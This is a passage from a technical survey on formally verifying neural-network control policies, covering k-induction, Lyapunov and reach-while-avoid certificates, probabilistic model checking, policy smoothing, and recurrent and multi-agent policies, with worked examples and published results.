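At −22.5, both columns use the same policy and starting states and differ only in the pilot. Even two proofs at −19.5 do not establish the full requirement, because the "worst" pilot makes the most dangerous choice at each step, and another choice might lead to a different advisory and a worse position later. A complete proof must cover every possible pilot response at each step.

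The single pendulum shows that the verification result also depends on when the policy acts. Three tools proved the policy safe when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which supports only policies that act continuously, found a run that fails to reach the required angles in time. The two results are compatible because they concern different closed loops.

### Computer systems and k copies of a policy

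Some environments have no simple equations of motion. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues introduced whiRL, a tool for verifying learned policies in computer networks. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to whiRL 2.0 and applied it to three systems:

- Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, to avoid congestion.
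- Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video.
- DeepRM assigns computing resources to waiting jobs.

These policies suit verification because their networks are fairly small and their inputs have clear meanings, unlike individual pixels. Aurora has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. Its 30 inputs are three measurements from each of the last ten steps: the change in delay, the delay relative to the lowest seen so far, and the sending rate relative to the arrival rate. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it.

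To check k decisions in a row, whiRL places k copies of the policy in one query and adds constraints that connect their inputs. Aurora's input is a sliding window of measurements, so each copy must receive the previous copy's input with the oldest step removed and a new one added. Five copies have 150 inputs and 240 hidden neurons, but the overlaps leave only 42 different input values. A standard verifier can then search for a sequence of k decisions that violates the property.

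The original whiRL started these sequences from the system's initial states, a technique called bounded model checking. It could find violations within k steps but could not rule out later ones. In one violation, Aurora slows down for some inputs with low delays and no lost data throughout its window, although it should never slow down in such excellent conditions.

### Extending a proof beyond k steps

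whiRL 2.0 adds k-induction, which lets a sequence start anywhere, including in states that the system may never reach. Suppose a system starts in state A and stays there, while two other states form a chain B → C → crash, and no state leads to B. A search for one step into the crash finds C → crash, and a search for two steps finds B → C → crash. A search for three steps finds nothing. Any run that crashes must therefore do so within two steps of its start, and bounded model checking from A rules that out. The system never crashes, however long it runs.

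The method can fail if an unreachable state also leads to itself. If the system could stay in B for any number of steps before moving to C, a sequence ending in the crash would exist for every k. The user then needs an invariant that separates the reachable states from the dangerous ones.

Amir and colleagues used k-induction for properties that require a good event to keep happening. If no sequence of k decisions lacks the event, it must occur at least once in every k decisions. They proved two such properties of Aurora:

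- In persistently excellent conditions, it eventually raises its sending rate. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- In persistently poor conditions, it eventually lowers its rate. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

The first proof shows that at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate, which is a stronger guarantee than that the rate eventually rises. This is compatible with the violation above, since Aurora may slow down at one decision and speed up at the next. To measure how serious the violation is, Amir and colleagues ran a binary search with the verifier and found a limit on how sharply Aurora can slow down in excellent conditions.

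A similar search on several newly trained versions of Aurora found that they behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs, although all had earned about the same reward in training. They failed to slow down under different kinds of poor conditions. Some failed only when the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

These results date from 2021. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that the whiRL papers had encoded an Aurora property incorrectly, and that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. Even a sound verifier will check the wrong property if someone writes the query incorrectly. Reinfier, the newer tool, uses a more concise language for properties, supports more kinds of network and can compare the results of several verifiers. For job scheduling, the Vegas framework, described in the section on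 graph networks, followed in 2022.

### Policies that act on camera images

When a policy steers by camera, the loop includes another function, which maps the state to an image. The policy then maps the image to an action. To compute the next reachable set, a verifier must account for every image the camera could take from any state in the current set.

An ε-ball around one photograph poorly represents the images a camera could take as a car moves. If the car moves ten centimetres sideways, the lane markings shift in the image and many pixels switch between white paint and dark asphalt. A ball large enough to include the new image would also include countless images that no camera on that road would take. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) listed realistic perception, including cameras and laser scanners, among the key open problems for closed loops. None of the 12 benchmarks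 in the 2026 round uses images as input.

One remedy is a geometric model of the camera. An object of width W at distance Z appears F · W/Z pixels wide, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide covers 45 pixels at a distance of 1,000 metres and 50 pixels at 900 metres. A verifier can use such formulas to determine which pixels show the runway from each position. It also has to track how the pixels depend on each other. If each pixel had its own independent range, the verifier would include impossible images, such as one that combines the runway's left edge as seen from 900 metres with its right edge as seen from 1,000. The formulas don't cover shadows, rain or worn paint, which would have to be modelled too.

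Another remedy is to train a network G to generate images from the state x and a few extra numbers z for features such as lighting. The loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(G(xₜ, z))).

The verifier can treat G and π as one network with only a few inputs. The road-image networks in the section on transformers have this form, but each query about them covers a single distance estimate, and verifying a closed loop would require bounds on many successive estimates. A proof also covers only the images that G can generate, so if G cannot produce glare from a low sun, the proof does not apply to scenes with that glare.

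A designer can avoid modelling pixels by assuming a limit on the perception error. In the earlier example, suppose the policy estimates x as x + ν, where |ν| ≤ 0.2. Then u = −0.5(x + ν), so x′ = 0.5x − 0.5ν, and the reachable set again approaches the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. This proof is easy, but someone still has to justify the limit of 0.2 for every image the camera might take, and test images can support it only statistically.

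### What a proof is worth when the model is wrong

A closed-loop proof applies to the real system if the model allows everything the real environment can do, but it may not hold at all if the model leaves something out. For example, suppose the model is x′ = x + u and the policy is u = −0.5x. A verifier can prove that a run starting at 1 is within 0.032 of zero after five steps. If the real system also has a steady wind that adds 0.3 at every step, the same run is still at 0.61 after five steps and never falls below 0.6.

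Adding a disturbance of up to 0.3 to the model would have revealed this. A larger disturbance limit makes the model cover more real environments, but it also enlarges the reachable sets and may leave the verifier unable to prove anything.

How much a small modelling error matters depends on the loop. Suppose the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most e, and the loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L per step. After T steps, the real and predicted states differ by at most

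e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With e = 0.05 and L = 0.5, the difference never exceeds 0.1, so a proof with a safety margin of 0.1 remains valid for any number of steps. With L = 1.5, the bound on the difference reaches 0.66 after five steps. A policy that pulls the system back towards its course therefore makes a proof less sensitive to modelling errors, as long as the designer can bound e.

Counterexamples are easier to check against reality than proofs. An engineer can repeat a failing run in a better simulator or on a test track to see whether the failure is real. A proof covers infinitely many runs, so a few successful tests do not show that the model it relies on is accurate for the rest.

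## A spacecraft controller and guarantees without a time limit

The proofs in the previous section mostly stop after a fixed number of decisions, because the computed reachable sets tend to loosen with every step. A certificate function removes that limit. It assigns a number V(x) to every state x, like the height of a ball on a hillside. If every step lowers the ball by at least some fixed amount, and all the unsafe states are higher than the start, the ball must reach the bottom without entering an unsafe state.

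### From one step to a whole run

Let x′ = f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x under the policy π. The task is to reach a goal set from every starting state without entering an unsafe set. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, call V a reach-while-avoid certificate if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

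- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V must also have a lower limit m, which it never goes below.

These conditions imply the guarantee. A run starts with V at or below β. While it is outside the goal, the third condition makes V fall, so V stays below β and the same condition applies at the next step. The run cannot enter an unsafe state, because V is at least α there. After t steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. Since V cannot go below m, the run reaches the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

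For the loop x′ = 0.5x, with starting states |x| ≤ 1, goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2, the function V = |x| is a certificate with β = 1 and α = 2. Each step reduces V by |x|/2, which is more than 0.05 outside the goal, so ε = 0.05. V has to fall by at most 0.9 to reach the goal, which takes at most 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps. The loop actually needs at most 4, since 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The bound is loose because it assumes the smallest possible drop at every step, while the first step from x = 1 reduces V by 0.5.

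When V is also a network, a verifier can check the third condition using two copies of V, a model of the environment and one copy of the policy, instead of a copy of the policy for every step. But the condition must hold at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β, including states that no run visits.

The guarantee holds only until the system reaches the goal, because the conditions do not restrict what happens afterwards. This is enough for a spacecraft that docks, but not for a drone that has to keep hovering.

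Two older kinds of certificate each cover half of the task. A barrier certificate proves only that the system stays safe. V need not decrease as long as it never rises above β, so the states with V(x) ≤ β form an invariant, like those in the section on recurrent networks. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for checking barrier certificates that are ReLU networks. A Lyapunov function proves that the system converges to a target state, because the function is zero there, positive everywhere else and decreasing at every step.

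### The docking task

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another one in a two-dimensional model. The policy receives the spacecraft's position and velocity, four numbers in all, and sets a thrust of up to 1 newton along each axis. The speed must never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 · d metres per second,

where d is the distance to the other spacecraft in metres. The docking benchmark that no tool proved in the 2026 competition has the same limit, but it starts about 100 metres away with the spacecraft already moving. Here it starts at rest within a few metres.

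Reinforcement learning alone produced policies that docked but often broke the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs, a policy with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the limit only 5% of the time. A policy with two layers of 64 neurons docked and kept to the limit in every run.

With the larger networks, the spacecraft took 50 to 60 steps on average to dock, too many to unroll. Mandal and colleagues also tried k-induction, but found no suitable property that held over a few steps, because the spacecraft sometimes has to manoeuvre before it can move closer. Finally, they divided the states into a grid and checked which cells could lead to which. Even with small cells, this produced loops that the real spacecraft would not follow.

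They simplified the original task. They cut the policy's hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced its smooth activation function with ReLU, and removed two inputs that depend nonlinearly on the state. They also shortened the starting distance for the initial training from 150 metres to 5 and changed the reward to discourage spiral approaches. The certificate network has two hidden layers of 30 neurons.

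The orbital model is linear, so the speed limit is the only part of the query that is not piecewise linear. The approximation projects a vector onto n evenly spaced directions and takes the largest result, which is never more than the vector's true length. Dividing this result by cos(π/n) gives a value that is never less than the true length. With eight directions, the two values differ by about 8%. The query uses both values to enlarge the unsafe set slightly, so a proof for the enlarged set also holds for the exact speed limit.

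### Training against counterexamples

The method trains the policy and the certificate together:

1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial policy.
2. Training adjusts the policy and V until both meet the conditions at every sampled state, with a small margin.
3. The verifier Marabou searches all the states for a violation.
4. If it finds one, the program adds nearby states to the training data and returns to step 2. If there is none, the proof is complete.

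Mandal and colleagues made this easier with filtering, which fixes V at −10 in the goal and at 1.2 in the unsafe set, with β = 1. The network then supplies V only for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states holds automatically, and so does the required decrease in V on any step into the goal. The verifier still has to prove that no step from a state with V(x) ≤ β leads into the unsafe set.

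To cover larger areas, they combined several certificates. For example, policy π₀ and certificate V₀ might cover starting points up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A second policy, π₁, then starts up to 5 metres away along each axis and must reach a state where V₀ is at most β. There the system switches to π₀, whose guarantee holds from all such states. The classifier cascades described earlier lacked this link, because one stage's certificate did not cover what the next stage would do.

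The table shows how many of five attempts produced a proof within 12 hours. A starting square of ±3 m contains all positions within 3 metres of the target along each axis.

| Starting square | Plain certificates | Filtered certificates | Fastest composed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not reported |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not reported |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 policies, 2.4 hours |
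| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 policies, 1.6 hours |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 policies, 1.8 hours |
| ±11 m | Not tested | Not tested | 5 policies, 5.7 hours |

Composition extends what the method can verify, but the 5.7 hours include only the fastest attempt at each stage. All the attempts for that certificate took about 85 hours in total, including three first-stage attempts that timed out. The published success rate of 100% covers only the last stage.

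The proof also gives no useful upper limit on docking time. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so if V has to fall by 1, the bound allows ten million steps, or about 116 days at one decision per second.

Such a small ε also leaves little room for numerical error. In these experiments, Marabou used the optimiser Gurobi, which by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶. The training target was a drop of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, so the actual drop may be larger than the proof requires.

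### Regions of stability

A hovering drone needs a guarantee that does not end at a goal. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a policy together with a Lyapunov function that falls by at least a fixed share κ at every step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x).

V then shrinks towards zero and the state converges to the target. For x′ = 0.5x and V = |x|, κ = 0.5 gives |x| ≤ 0.5ᵗ after t steps. This bound also correctly gives 4 steps for the earlier goal.

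A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it converges. To verify part of this region, Yang and colleagues choose a box B around the target and a threshold ρ. For every state in B, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ ρ or that V falls by enough and the next state is still in B. If this check succeeds, every run that starts in B with V below ρ stays there and converges.

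Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified only the largest region of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give the example of the loop x′ = 0.9x in two dimensions, where V is the sum of the squared coordinates and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The earlier methods certify a disc with an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. The older requirement made a proof impossible for a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), because a simple attack kept finding violations during training.

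*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) checked its conditions with mixed-integer programming, which required the environment to be piecewise linear. Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, extended to trigonometric functions, and run it only after training. During training they search for counterexamples with gradient attacks, which take much less computation than calling a verifier in every round.

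They also report the first certified neural policies that do not observe the full state. One quadrotor receives only six distances from a laser scanner, and a second network estimates the rest of the state. The verifier has to include the estimation errors as additional state variables, which brings the total to eight.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) include the verifier's bounds in training, as IBP training does for classifiers. They divide B into smaller boxes and train the networks so that the bounds prove the condition on as many boxes as possible. If the bounds fail to prove it on a box, the program splits that box. α,β-CROWN later starts from these boxes instead of B.

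The table gives each certified region as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues used, calculated from the published volumes, which are estimates from grid points.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: share, verification time | Shi and colleagues: share, verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 41.5%, 33 s | 87.7%, 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 50.8%, 39 s | 57.8%, 3.0 s |
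| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 hours | 1.0%, 49 s |
| Quadrotor, laser scanner | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.11%, 0.8 hours |

Yang and colleagues list a box half as large for the full-state quadrotor, which would double their share to 0.12%.

The percentages are very small partly because of the number of dimensions. A region with 0.11% of the volume of an eight-dimensional box has the same volume as a box 43% as wide in every direction. For Yang and colleagues' region, the equivalent width is 23%. The 164-fold improvement in volume that Shi and colleagues report for this system therefore corresponds to slightly less than a doubling in width.

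In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) work in continuous time, where V must fall at every instant. They report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. Their verification was also 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas used in earlier work. The proof leaves out a small set around the target because the trained V is not exactly zero there, so it shows only that the system gets very close to the target, which is usually enough in practice.

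### When the search finds no certificate

Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since someone still has to find a certificate and verify it. If the search fails, the result is UNKNOWN. A violation of the third condition shows that this V does not decrease at some state, which doesn't necessarily mean that the policy crashes.

A certificate exists if the policy safely reaches the goal within N steps from every starting state. Let V(x) be the number of steps the policy needs from x, or N + 1 if it does not reach the goal safely within N steps. V falls by exactly 1 at each step, so the conditions hold with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1. The difficulty is representing this function with a network small enough to verify.

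Zubov's theorem, which Li and colleagues use in training, gives a similar result for continuous time. It describes a function W that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. For the system dx/dt = −x + x³, W = x² is such a function. The region is the interval from −1 to 1, because beyond 1, x³ is larger than x and the state moves away from 0. For most systems nobody knows a formula for W, so Li and colleagues train a network to approximate it and use the network's values to choose training points on both sides of the estimated edge.

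The type of function also matters. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) discusses a two-variable system that always converges but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Networks can represent functions that polynomials cannot, which is one reason to learn certificates. The paper notes, however, that no general method is guaranteed to find a certificate.

### Known dynamics and few state variables

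All these proofs, like those over a fixed number of steps, depend on a model of the environment. A certificate tolerates some error in the model if V falls by a wide enough margin. Suppose V differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them. If the real next state is within e of the predicted one, V still falls by at least ε − Le at each step. In the example with V = |x|, L is 1 and ε is 0.05. With an error of up to 0.03, V still falls by at least 0.02 per step, and the system reaches the goal within 45 steps instead of 18.

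For the spacecraft, this argument gives almost no protection, because ε is only 10⁻⁷. A designer could require a larger ε, but that would make the search harder. The model is also a linear approximation of orbital motion and includes no disturbances. Other researchers have extended Lyapunov methods to systems with unknown dynamics, but Yang and colleagues report that this work covered only two state variables.

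The number of state variables is a harder limit to overcome. The policies of Yang and colleagues have only two to four hidden layers of eight neurons, so the difficulty comes mainly from covering the state space. For the quadrotor with a laser scanner, α,β-CROWN had to examine about 2.7 billion boxes, even after training meant to make verification easy. Shi and colleagues say verification may still fail after training, especially with many variables. The competition's proofs for a 12-variable quadrotor avoid this difficulty because they cover only five seconds and a limited set of starting states.

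An earlier result for a six-variable aircraft depended on a programming error. The proof was supposed to leave out only a small box around the target, where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state with at least one coordinate that small. If all six coordinates range from −1 to 1, the verifier checked only 53% of the states. After the verifier's developers corrected the error, their training no longer succeeded on this aircraft, although Shi and colleagues later certified a policy for it.

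Composing certificates lets each one cover a smaller area, but every certificate still depends on all the state variables. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies composition to systems made of connected parts, where each certificate could depend on fewer variables.

### Proofs for a policy that changes

Mandal and colleagues retrain the policy along with the certificate, so their proof covers the retrained policy, not the one that reinforcement learning produced. Retraining is necessary if the original policy is unsafe, since no certificate exists for a policy that breaks the speed limit from an allowed starting state. But the retraining objective contains only the certificate conditions, so the new policy may use more fuel or take longer to dock, and the owner has to test its performance again.

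If the policy must stay fixed, the search can adjust only the certificate, as Yarbrough and colleagues do for a given closed loop. Their certificate V is a ReLU network, so it divides the state space into regions where it is linear. In each region, they check that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners, then use branch and bound on the exact equations of motion to check that V decreases. One early candidate with eight neurons produced 16 regions and failed in ten of them. Training then continued with the counterexamples from those ten regions.

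Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is as hard as the ReLU queries in the first section. They also assume that the equations of motion have no kinks. A policy with smooth activation functions can meet this assumption, but a ReLU policy such as the spacecraft's generally does not.

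## Random policies, memory and several agents

The policies in the last three sections always take the same action when they observe the same state. Many trained policies choose actions at random, because randomness helps an agent explore during training and can break ties. For example, two identical robots that meet in a corridor and always dodge towards the same wall will block each other forever, but random choices eventually let them pass.

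A random policy usually converts its scores into action probabilities with softmax. Softmax never gives an action a probability of zero, so the policy can choose an unsafe action in any state that offers one. A yes-or-no query about whether it could do so therefore returns UNSAFE, however rarely the policy errs. Chance events in the environment cause the same problem. If a robot's wheels slip in one step out of 1,000, a worst-case proof has to allow for a slip at every step. A more useful requirement limits the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

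### Merging states into regions

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper limit on that probability. They assume a finite list of actions and an environment with known equations, in which only the policy's choices are random. Their method merges the infinitely many states into regions and works outwards from the starting states:

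1. An exact optimiser finds the lowest and highest score of each action in a region, and the method turns these into limits on the action's probability.
2. If the limits for any action are too far apart, the method splits the region and repeats step 1 on the pieces.
3. For each piece and action, it computes a new region that contains every possible next state.
4. It continues from the new regions until it has covered k steps.

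The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker PRISM then finds the highest failure probability that the ranges allow. It also uses the worst piece of each region, because the true state could be in any of the pieces.

Suppose that the next step from some region leads

- to failure with probability 0.02 to 0.05;
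- to an edge region with probability 0.10 to 0.30, where the chance of a later failure is at most 0.4;
- to a central region with probability 0.65 to 0.90, where that chance is at most 0.1.

The worst case puts as much probability as possible on the most dangerous outcomes, which gives 0.05 + 0.30 · 0.4 + 0.65 · 0.1 = 0.235. Taking the upper end of every range would give 0.26, but those probabilities add up to 1.25.

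The printed formula for step 1 uses 1 − l where it should use l, the lower limit of each other action's score. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and every other score is at its lower limit. For two actions with known scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.73.

### How splitting narrows the result

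Wide ranges add up over a run. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe action is between 0.02 and 0.05 everywhere in a region, and a run stays there for ten steps. The chance of at least one unsafe action is then between

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18 and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Now split the region into a left half, where the chance is 0.02 to 0.03, and a right half, where it is 0.04 to 0.05. If the environment's equations show that the run spends five steps in each half, the limits become

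1 − 0.98⁵ · 0.96⁵ = 0.26 and 1 − 0.97⁵ · 0.95⁵ = 0.34.

If the equations do not determine which half the run is in, the model checker has to assume the right half at every step, so the upper limit stays at 0.40.

To decide where to split a region, Bacci and Parker sample the policy at 1,000 points in it and look for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely. They tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, avoiding a collision with the car ahead, and balancing a pendulum. The regions were rectangles, octagons (which can also have diagonal sides) or more general shapes. To save time, the method can absorb a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows some of the results.

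| Task | Steps | Regions | Upper limit on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting set | 20 | Rectangles, absorbed | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, large starting set | 20 | Rectangles, absorbed | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, large starting set | 20 | Rectangles, not absorbed | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Ball, large starting set | 20 | Octagons, absorbed | 0 | 33 min |
| Car, coarse splitting | 7 | Rectangles, absorbed | 0.62 | 29 min |
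| Car, finer splitting | 7 | Octagons, not absorbed | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles, absorbed | 0.057 | 71 min |

The method proves only upper limits, so a high limit is not evidence of danger. For the ball's large starting set, it produced limits of 0.63, 0.006 and 0 on the same task, depending only on how it formed its regions.

The published failure probabilities of 0 are weaker evidence about the policy than they seem. Softmax gives every action some probability, so if the failure probability is exactly 0, no sequence of 20 actions leads to failure, and any other policy with the same actions would pass too. Otherwise, the published zeros are very small numbers rounded down.

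The car result covers a very short time. In the worst starting state, the car is 3 metres behind the car ahead and moving 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. Even if it braked throughout, it would hit the car ahead after about 0.84 seconds. A limit of 0.031 for all starting states can therefore hold only if the seven decisions take less time than that. Bacci and Parker write that the horizons in their results are typically the longest they could check in three hours.

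*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) argues that such methods scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons. It starts from a Markov decision process that already describes the environment, so the size of the network does not limit the method. If there are finitely many states, a program can run the network in each one and record the probabilities. Users state requirements in a logic for probabilities, such as "the chance of a collision within 100 steps is below 0.01". The number of states does limit the method, because it grows rapidly with the number of variables.

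### Guaranteed reward under attack

Noise can also protect a policy. An attacker who slightly alters a policy's observations may reduce the total reward it collects in a run. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guarantees a minimum for a smoothed policy, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. A developer runs the smoothed policy many times without an attack and records the total rewards. If the reward reaches a certain level with probability p, then under any attack of size B it still does so with probability at least

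Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. B is the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole run. An attack with B = 0.1 that is spread evenly over 100 steps can therefore change each observation by only 0.01.

Suppose the reward is never negative and, without an attack, reaches 50 in 99% of runs and 100 in 95%. With σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, the reward under attack still reaches 50 in at least 96.6% of runs and 100 in at least 87.4%. The average reward under attack is then at least 50 · 0.966 + 50 · 0.874 = 92, compared with 97 by the same calculation without an attack. For B = 0.4, the guaranteed share of runs that reach 100 falls to 36%.

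The formula resembles those for smoothed classifiers and detectors but needs a separate proof, because someone attacking a policy can adapt each change to what has happened so far, which depends on the earlier noise. In an attack on a classifier, the change to the image is fixed before the noise is drawn. A smoothed policy needs only one run of its network per decision, unlike a smoothed detector.

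*CROP* (2021) adds noise along the whole run to bound either the average reward or a percentile, such as the reward that 90% of runs exceed. It can also smooth each state separately, which gives an absolute lower limit on the reward. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), CROP can also certify that the action in a single state does not change.

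Most of these limits apply to a policy that adds noise, and none applies to the original policy. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduced the success rate of every tested policy to about 65% even without an attack. The paper therefore recommends using the unsmoothed policy and treats the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the policy behaves.

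*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the guarantees to attacks on either observations or actions, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have higher guaranteed rewards. These guarantees need only a simulator, whereas Bacci and Parker's method needs equations that describe the environment. However, the guarantees are based on samples, and a high average reward does not rule out a rare crash.

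### Policies with memory

A robot that sees only the cells next to it has to remember what it saw earlier. Its policy is often a recurrent network, whose hidden state serves as memory. The same observation can then lead to different actions depending on the hidden state, so verification requires knowing which hidden states can occur with that observation.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example of what goes wrong if the verifier allows too many. A network with one memory value z and two inputs between 0 and 1 computes

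zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z always stays at 0. Interval bounds allow the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. If the policy acted unsafely whenever z exceeded 2, the verifier would report a possible failure even though z never leaves 0.

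Hosseini and colleagues try these fast bounds first. If they fail, an exact optimiser analyses the policy and the environment together. It starts from the initial memory, so it considers only memories that can arise in the model. This avoids rewriting the policy as an unrolled feed-forward network. The fast bounds still help, because they show which ReLUs are always active or inactive.

Their requirements can use "always" and "eventually" without a time limit. No algorithm can settle every such requirement, but an invariant can prove that something always holds. A run disproves "eventually" if it returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, before reaching its goal, because it can then repeat that loop forever.

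On CartPole, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever, and each query took less than 12 seconds. A policy with one such layer failed. The proof covers a narrow set of starting states, with the pole upright and the cart in the centre. They replaced the equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations, so the guarantee applies to the original equations only if it allows for the approximation error. On LunarLander, checking the tenth step for a policy with two layers of 32 units took between 396 and 553 seconds. They describe this as roughly ten times faster than the best earlier method, but their figures for that step show a factor of about four.

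An alternative is to learn from experience which memories can occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces RNN-ProVe, which records the hidden states that appear during training and trains a classifier to recognise them. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts as possible in a given situation, and measures how many lead to a wrong action.

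The table shows results for robots that must avoid obstacles on a grid. The margins are for a stated confidence of 99%. The last column comes from a much slower method that uses linear bounds and the same classifier.

| Grid | Hidden units | Violations, all hidden states | Violations, accepted hidden states | Slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 1.43% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% |
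| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | No result in 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, almost all the apparent violations came from hidden states that the classifier rejected. RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second, while the slower method took nearly four minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next.

These figures are estimates, not proofs. On the largest grid, the margin is three times the estimate, so the true rate could be zero or above 3%. The margins also assume that the classifier's measured accuracy holds for randomly drawn hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the result depends on how many of the possible histories training covered. They describe the possible hidden states as a lower-dimensional set, like a sheet of paper in a room, which random samples would almost never hit. Yet the classifier accepted about 13% of the samples on the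 smallest grid, so it probably also accepts many hidden states that are only close to real ones. Some of the remaining violations may therefore be impossible too.

### Several agents

Two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and each follows a policy that never enters an occupied cell. A verifier can prove this for each robot alone. If both move forward at the same time, they collide in the cell, which was empty when each robot checked it.

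Separate proofs are enough if the individual requirements together imply the joint one and each proof covers everything the other agents might do. Suppose one robot may move only at even steps and the other only at odd steps, and neither may enter an occupied cell. If a verifier proves that each robot obeys both rules, they cannot collide, because only one moves at a time. Without such a rule, a proof for one robot must allow for any move by the other. This is sound, but might forbid a robot from ever entering a cell the other could reach.

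In their survey, Marzari and colleagues call it an open problem to determine when separate checks guarantee a team's safety. Marzari and Marchesini avoid this problem by defining a violation as a mistake by at least one agent. In their test, two robots must push a box together, and each must choose "push" when it stands in front of the box. With memories of 16 and 32 units, the estimated violation rates were 1.18% and 1.73% respectively, again with margins larger than the estimates. Each figure is the rate of the worse robot. If both robots had a rate of 1.73%, at least one could fail in up to 3.46% of cases.

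Hosseini and colleagues check the agents jointly, which covers interactions but takes far more computation, since four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions at every step. They tested teams of two and four agents that move towards landmarks, using policies with two layers of eight units and time limits of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the time limit. The requirements covered only whether the first agent reaches a landmark, not whether agents collide.

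The published results of this test also contradict each other. According to them, the agent reaches a landmark and stays there for t steps, but does not always return to one within t steps. In the formulas that were checked, the first property implies the second, so the two labels may have been swapped.

Another approach replaces the networks with simpler models. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, train decision trees to imitate agents that exchange messages, then verify the trees. Agents that used a fixed set of messages were easier to imitate than those sending continuous values, and verification was three to four times faster. In random simulations of the original networks, the verified safety properties deviated by less than 0.6 percentage points. The proof covers only the trees, so a network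 may still fail in a rare situation where it and its tree choose different actions.
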